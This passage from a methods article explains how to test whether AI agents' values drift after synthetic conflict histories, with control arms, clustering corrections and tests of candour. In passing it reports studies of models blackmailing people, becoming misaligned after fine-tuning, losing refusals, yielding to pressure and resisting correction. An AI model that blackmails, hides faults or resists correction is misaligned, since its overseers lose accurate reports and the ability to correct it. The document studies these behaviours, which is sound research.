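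According to a blog summary of *Teaching Claude Why*, 3 million tokens of advice to users with ethical dilemmas improved behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of test-like cases. Adding system prompts and tool descriptions to the training situations also helped the good behaviour generalise, even when the tasks didn't require the tools. This is the most direct evidence here that varied settings help trained behaviour generalise. The advice result is weaker evidence for variety because the advice also taught ethical reasoning.

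Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. A synthetic office history is also a story about an AI, since the generator writes the assistant's replies unless the laboratory leaves those out. If the assistant stays patient and honest through every quarrel, training on its replies could teach the agent to do the same.

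The result can also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical training in how to behave but adopted different values because of synthetic documents about their intended values that the researchers had used in earlier training. A laboratory therefore can't assume that histories which leave one agent unchanged will do the same for another.

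### Changes that look like value drift

Training can reduce an agent's ability to do a task as well as its willingness. If it points out three errors in a report instead of six, it may have become less candid or just worse at finding errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that tests of emergent misalignment can confuse the two, so their own test tracks ability, coherence and refusals, and compares harmful training sets with matched harmless ones.

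A drop in refusals is particularly easy to misread. Schaffelder and Gatt confirmed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training answers are harmless. Fine-tuning itself might therefore make an agent trained on conflict histories comply with more harmful requests, and the laboratory could mistake this for an effect of bullying by users.

An agent could also copy the assistant in the histories. If the generator always writes an assistant that gives in after the user shouts, the agent may learn to give in from hundreds of examples. That may be a lasting change in its values, but it would come from the replies the generator wrote, and a real assistant under the same pressure might have stood firm.

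### Real changes that a test could miss

The same kind of training can cancel a real effect. Askin and colleagues misaligned their models, then trained them on good answers from each combination of subject and task. Almost any combination brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero. If conflict made an agent less candid, training on ordinary exchanges from the same histories, in which the assistant is candid, could reverse the change before anyone tested for it.

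A change may also be present but too small to appear in the agent's answers. During one of Feng's training runs, the probability of the word "cat" rose steadily from the beginning, but the model never gave that answer in the first thousand steps because the sampling software discarded unlikely tokens, as nucleus sampling does. A laboratory with access to token probabilities could detect such a change much earlier than one that only reads the agent's answers.

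Value drift may appear smaller, or not appear at all, if the laboratory trains the agent with one system prompt and tests it with another, or trains it on chats and tests it on code. A single score can also hide drift. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models with 13 training sets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. An agent that became more honest with users but less willing to accept correction might receive the same total score as before.

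## Designing controls and judging a reported drift

A laboratory can catch many of these errors by giving different histories to groups, or arms, of otherwise identical agents. All arms need the same system prompt and the same tests, since Menon and colleagues found that even minor changes to a system prompt can produce consistent differences in behaviour.

### The six arms

In the office example, some agents receive no history. Their scores show how candid the agent is to start with and, if the laboratory tests many copies, how much candour varies by chance.

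Other agents read neutral histories from the same generator. The laboratory makes each one by taking the plan for a conflict history and replacing every quarrel with an ordinary exchange of similar length, on the same date and about the same work. A difference between the neutral and conflict arms then can't come from length, the generator's general style or the rest of the plot.

A second generator then rewrites both the conflict histories and the neutral histories, keeping every event, date and outcome but changing the wording. Both sides of the comparison then share its style, and the laboratory can see whether the result depends on how one model describes a quarrel. Any bias in the events remains, so if nine in ten quarrels ended with an apology in the original histories, they still do in the rewritten ones. To test for this bias, the laboratory can have the second generator plan its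 own histories from the same brief.

Another arm receives the conflict histories with their episodes in random order. This keeps the wording and the number of quarrels but disrupts the story's sequence.

The last arm uses a small set of real histories and is the only one that can reveal a bias shared by all the generators. People can take 20 real histories that contain conflict and write a second version of each, replacing the quarrels with ordinary exchanges. This is better than comparing users who shout at an assistant with users who don't, because the two groups may differ in many other ways. Twenty pairs are too few to correct the synthetic result precisely. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate a simulation's bias reliably still need the simulation.

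If the laboratory trains its agents instead, each arm becomes a training set. The sets should be the same length, and the laboratory should train on each with the same settings and number of steps. For the shuffled arm, it should reorder the episodes inside each history, because training software usually shuffles whole documents anyway. Having 200 agents each read one history gives a sample size of 200, but training one model on 200 histories gives a sample size of one, however many questions the model answers. Each arm therefore needs several training runs, each with a different sample of histories.

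### A worked example

Suppose the experiment produces these average candour scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each synthetic arm has 200 agents, and the numbers are invented:

| History | Generator A | Generator B, same events | Real histories and edited versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Neutral | 65 | 62 | 64 |
| Conflict | 61 | 68 | 67 |
| Neutral, shuffled | 65 | not tested | not tested |
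| Conflict, shuffled | 62 | not tested | not tested |

For generator A, the naive change is 61 − 70 = −9, which suggests conflict makes the agent much less candid. Against the neutral arm, the change is 61 − 65 = −4, so more than half of the naive drop came from having any history at all. If the histories are independent, the standard error is 1.5 points, as in the earlier example, so a laboratory using only generator A could report a statistically significant loss of candour.

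The conclusion reverses with generator B. The naive change is −2, but the change against the neutral arm is 68 − 62 = +6, which is four standard errors in the other direction. A laboratory that happened to choose generator B would report that conflict makes agents more candid.

It would also be wrong to average the two generators' results, (−4 + 6) ÷ 2 = +1, and report "almost no effect". Both generators described the same events, so the 10-point gap must come from how they described them. Perhaps generator A's users sound hurt when they shout, while generator B's sound only impatient. The laboratory should read a sample of the quarrels to find out.

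The real histories show a change of +3. If the 20 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −6 to 12. That range is compatible with either generator. This experiment would show that the agent's candour depends on how somebody describes a quarrel, but not whether real conflict raises or lowers candour.

### Why more histories from one generator don't help

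Histories from one template, meaning a shared prompt and outline, tend to lead to similar scores. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between templates and not within them. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for how much larger a sample must be to make up for such clustering:

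design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of histories per template. For 200 histories from one template with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8, so they are equivalent to about 200 / 40.8 = 4.9 independent histories. Even 2,000 histories from that template would be equivalent to only about five. With ten histories from each of 20 templates, the design effect falls to 2.8, and the 200 histories are equivalent to about 71 independent ones.

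A correlation of 0.2 is fairly high, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.2. In Tallam's pilot, where each cluster was a set of ten answers generated with the same random seed, the estimates ranged from 0.015 to 0.079, though three seeds are too few for a precise figure. But even a correlation of 0.015 would reduce 200 histories from one template to the equivalent of about 50 independent ones.

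The spread of scores within one template does not reveal this, because the template shifts all of its histories together, so the laboratory needs several templates to estimate the correlation. If it uses the same templates in the conflict and neutral arms, anything a template adds equally to both cancels out when the arms are compared. The correlation that matters is then between conflict–neutral differences from the same template.

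More templates don't reduce a bias that all the templates share:

expected squared error = bias² + (variance ÷ number of independent histories)

For a tilt of 8 points, as in the earlier example of false drift, the first term stays at 64 no matter how small the second becomes.

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) illustrates the danger with a test question that 40 per cent of real students and 60 per cent of simulated ones would answer correctly. The confidence interval is too wide to be useful with six or fewer simulated students, and with about 18 or more it is so narrow that it excludes the true 40 per cent.

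Their remedy is to take questions for which they already have human answers and find the largest number of simulated answers at which the confidence intervals still usually contain the human result. On opinion questions, GPT-4o's answers were equivalent to those of about 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models they tested. On school mathematics, the models' answers were equivalent to those of around 20 people or fewer. To use the method for drift, the laboratory would need several outcomes that it had already measured with real histories.

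### Too little variation within each arm

A narrow set of histories can also make an effect look large. The best evidence for this comes from research on simulated survey respondents. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes their lack of variance as a consistent finding. For example, Anthis, Liu and colleagues report in *Position* (2025) that when asked to choose a number from 11 to 20 in a game, models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied much more and had a median of 17.

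Suchecki and Florès (2026, *Answering the persona, not the person*) examined which variation is missing from model answers. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in a European survey, and compared the answers to 15 attitude questions. The variance explained by these attributes, as a share of the total variance in the human answers, was 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini and 0.192 for the people themselves. Repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12 per cent as much variation as the attributes left unexplained in people.

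A generator told that a user is in conflict with the assistant may similarly let that fact determine too much and make the user irritable in every message. The contrast between the conflict and neutral arms would then be sharper than in real offices, and the agents' scores within each arm might be more uniform. This is an inference from survey answers, since Suchecki and Florès didn't study histories or the agents that read them.

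A standardised effect size divides the difference between two arms by the standard deviation, so it grows when scores vary less. A 4-point drop is an effect of 0.27 if the standard deviation is 15, and 0.53 if it is 7.5. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that low variation in models' responses can inflate both effect sizes and statistical power. The laboratory should therefore report the change in points and compare the spread of scores in its synthetic arms with the spread among agents that read real histories.

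Synthetic data can also contain relationships that don't appear in human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) looked at seven indirect effects that were not significant in human data, and four were significant in the models' pooled answers. In an indirect effect, one factor influences an outcome through another.

### Treating templates and generators as random factors

Psychologists have long made a similar mistake with words, testing a few examples and drawing a conclusion about the whole class. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces discussion of this "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" to a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) gives an example from brain imaging. A brain region that responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak" may not respond more to nouns than to verbs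 in general.

Adding participants makes the problem worse, because it makes the result for those six words more precise but no more general. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, Westfall and colleagues found that correcting the analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17 per cent with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67 per cent with 64 participants and 16 stimuli.

The usual analysis is correct if every participant sees a completely different set of stimuli. The office experiment doesn't meet this condition if the agents' histories share templates and a generator, even though each agent reads its own history.

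Statisticians deal with this by distinguishing fixed factors from random ones. Conflict is a fixed factor, because the laboratory wants to compare those particular conditions. Templates are a random factor, because the 20 in the experiment stand for all the outlines the laboratory might have used. A mixed model includes both kinds:

candour = baseline + template + generator + conflict × (average effect + template difference + generator difference) + noise

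"Conflict" is 1 in the conflict arm and 0 in the neutral arm. The differences inside the parentheses, called random slopes, let the effect of conflict vary between templates. Without them, the model still lets overall scores differ between templates but assumes that conflict changes candour equally in all of them, which would make the average effect look too certain.

The uncertainty of the average effect then has three parts:

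variance = G ÷ generators + T ÷ templates + H ÷ pairs of histories

G and T are the variances of the effect between generators and between templates, and H is the variance of a single conflict–neutral difference. If these are 25, 36 and 450, the standard error with one generator, one template and 200 pairs is 8.0 points, although an analysis that ignored G and T would give 1.5. Using ten times as many pairs would reduce the true standard error only to 7.8, while spreading the original 200 pairs over four generators and 40 templates would reduce it to 3.1.

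*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a fuller version of this calculation to tests that use models as judges. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than the corrected ones. Messing recommends estimating the variances in a small pilot, then spending the budget where it reduces the error most. The pilot should include at least two histories for each combination of template and generator, because a single output per prompt can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation between outputs (*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, 2026).

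It is less clear whether generators should be a random factor. Messing treats prompts as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose their models deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models. A laboratory studying drift, however, wants a conclusion that holds whichever model wrote the histories, and two generators are far too few to support one. With effects of −4 and +6, the 95 per cent interval for the average over all possible generators runs from about −63 to 65. With ten generators whose effects varied as much, the interval would extend about 5 points either side of the average.

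Few laboratories will use ten generators. A reasonable compromise is to use dozens of templates, treat those as random, and report the effect separately for each generator. If the direction of the effect differs between generators, the laboratory shouldn't claim a direction.

### Shuffling, dose and washout tests

These tests help explain an effect after the laboratory has found one. In the worked example, shuffling the episodes changed generator A's effect from −4 to −3, a difference well within chance. The agent's response apparently didn't depend on the order of events, such as a gradual escalation. The effect could still be real, because an agent could respond to the number of quarrels regardless of their order.

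Shuffling may also change little because the generator wrote each month as a separate episode, leaving no causal chain to break. To check, the laboratory can ask people to distinguish original histories from shuffled ones. If they can't, the test measures the histories more than the agent.

If shuffling the history removes the effect, the order of events may have mattered, or the shuffled history may not make sense. The laboratory can make the second explanation less likely by moving whole episodes, correcting their dates and keeping each apology after the quarrel it refers to. It should also test a version that leaves the last month in place, in case the agent responds mainly to what it read most recently.

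A dose test varies the number of quarrels, for example 0, 5, 10 and 20, in histories of the same length. If candour falls steadily as quarrels increase, the cause is probably conflict or something that accompanies it. The test can't distinguish the two, because 20 quarrels may also bring 20 apologies. The laboratory can separate quarrels from apologies by keeping ten quarrels in every history and varying how many end in an apology. If candour changes only with the apologies, the number of quarrels isn't the cause.

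If candour drops after the first few quarrels and then stays level, a single rule or striking remark may be responsible. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes how to find it by removing one item from an agent's memory and repeating the test with everything else unchanged.

A washout test checks whether a change lasts after the conflict stops. If an agent only reads its history, deleting that history gives the model the same input it would have had with no history. Tallam notes, about a planned experiment with this design, that any remaining difference from the baseline is then random variation. Recovery after deletion therefore doesn't show that the agent's values have recovered.

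A more useful control deletes the history but keeps any notes the agent wrote, or adds several neutral months after the last quarrel. If the change fades after the neutral months, the extra text may only have diluted the conflict. To test for this, another version can put the same months before the first quarrel, which keeps the total text the same and changes only how recent the quarrels are.

A change that persists may still not be value drift. In an experiment before the April pilot, Tallam replaced the cautious self-description of an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini with a decisive one, let the agent collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the cautious description. A judge model's rating of the agent's decisiveness rose from 2.0 to 7.0 and then fell only to 5.4, so 68 per cent of the increase remained. But the agent still had the memories and may have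 been following the preferences in them.

For trained agents, the equivalent test is to train them further on neutral histories. Any further training can change an agent's answers, so the laboratory should give the neutral arm the same extra training and then compare the two arms again.

### Choosing outcome measures

A good test of candour differs from the histories in subject and wording. For example, the agent could review a museum's plan for moving a collection, with six faults planted in it. A program counts the faults the agent mentions unprompted, then counts how many the agent finds when told to look. If the agent finds all six on request but volunteers only three, it has become less forthcoming without losing the ability to find faults.

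When an answer can be scored with fixed rules, those rules are safer than a judge's impression. Dabas and colleagues used a model as a judge while developing their scenarios, but measured the final results with rules that checked which tool settings had changed.

The test can't avoid every word in the histories, but words that are equally common in the conflict and neutral histories should affect both arms similarly. The laboratory should replace words in the test that are much more common in the conflict histories than in the neutral ones, such as "blunt" or "harsh". It can also give half the agents in each arm a second version of the test that uses synonyms. If the effect is larger in one version, shared wording is probably part of the cause.

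This can matter even for one sentence in a long memory. In the Llama model whose internals Dabas and colleagues examined, biased memories that shared words with a tool setting received much more of the model's attention than those that didn't.

If candour is too subtle for rules to score, the laboratory should use several judge models and hide the history from them. In one of Messing's safety tests, differences between judges accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent but cost nine times as much.

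The laboratory should also decide in advance on the scoring threshold and the starting point from which it will measure drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), GPT-4o's personas showed value drift in 1.9 per cent of cases under strict scoring and 0.8 per cent under lenient scoring. The study measured drift from each persona's first two conversations and found that the simulated population's values could be distorted even when few individuals drifted. An office experiment that first tested the agent in February could similarly miss a change caused by the January messages, so the starting point should be the agent with no history.

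### Judging someone else's result

A reader can often identify the likeliest problem from the pattern of results and the list of arms:

| Reported pattern | Likeliest artefact | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a history differ from agents without one | The length or general style of the added text | Compare with neutral histories of the same length from the same generator |
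| Conflict and neutral histories differ, but one generator wrote both | The way that generator describes conflict | Have a second generator rewrite both sets, then test a few real histories |
| Two generators agree after rewriting the same events | A tilt in the shared plot, such as too many apologies | Have each generator plan its own events, and compare with real histories |
| Hundreds of histories give a tiny p-value | The analysis counts near-copies as independent | Ask how many templates there were, and repeat the analysis with templates as a random factor |
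| The standardised effect is large but the change in points is small | Histories within each arm are too alike | Compare the spread of scores with the spread for real histories |
| One quarrel has almost the full effect | An explicit rule or a striking remark | Remove that item, leave the rest and test again |
| The effect grows with the number of quarrels | Something that accompanies every quarrel | Keep the number of quarrels fixed and vary how they end |
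| The effect appears on a questionnaire but not in tasks | Wording shared with the histories | Repeat the questionnaire with synonyms and a new subject |
| The agent recovers when researchers delete its history | The agent has the same input as before the experiment | Keep its notes, or add neutral months after the conflict |
| A trained agent differs from the original model | Chance differences between training runs, or lost ability | Train several copies on conflict and neutral data, and test ability separately |
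| The average score doesn't change | Opposite changes cancel out, or the histories lack the event that matters | Examine individual scores, then add events from real records that the histories lack |
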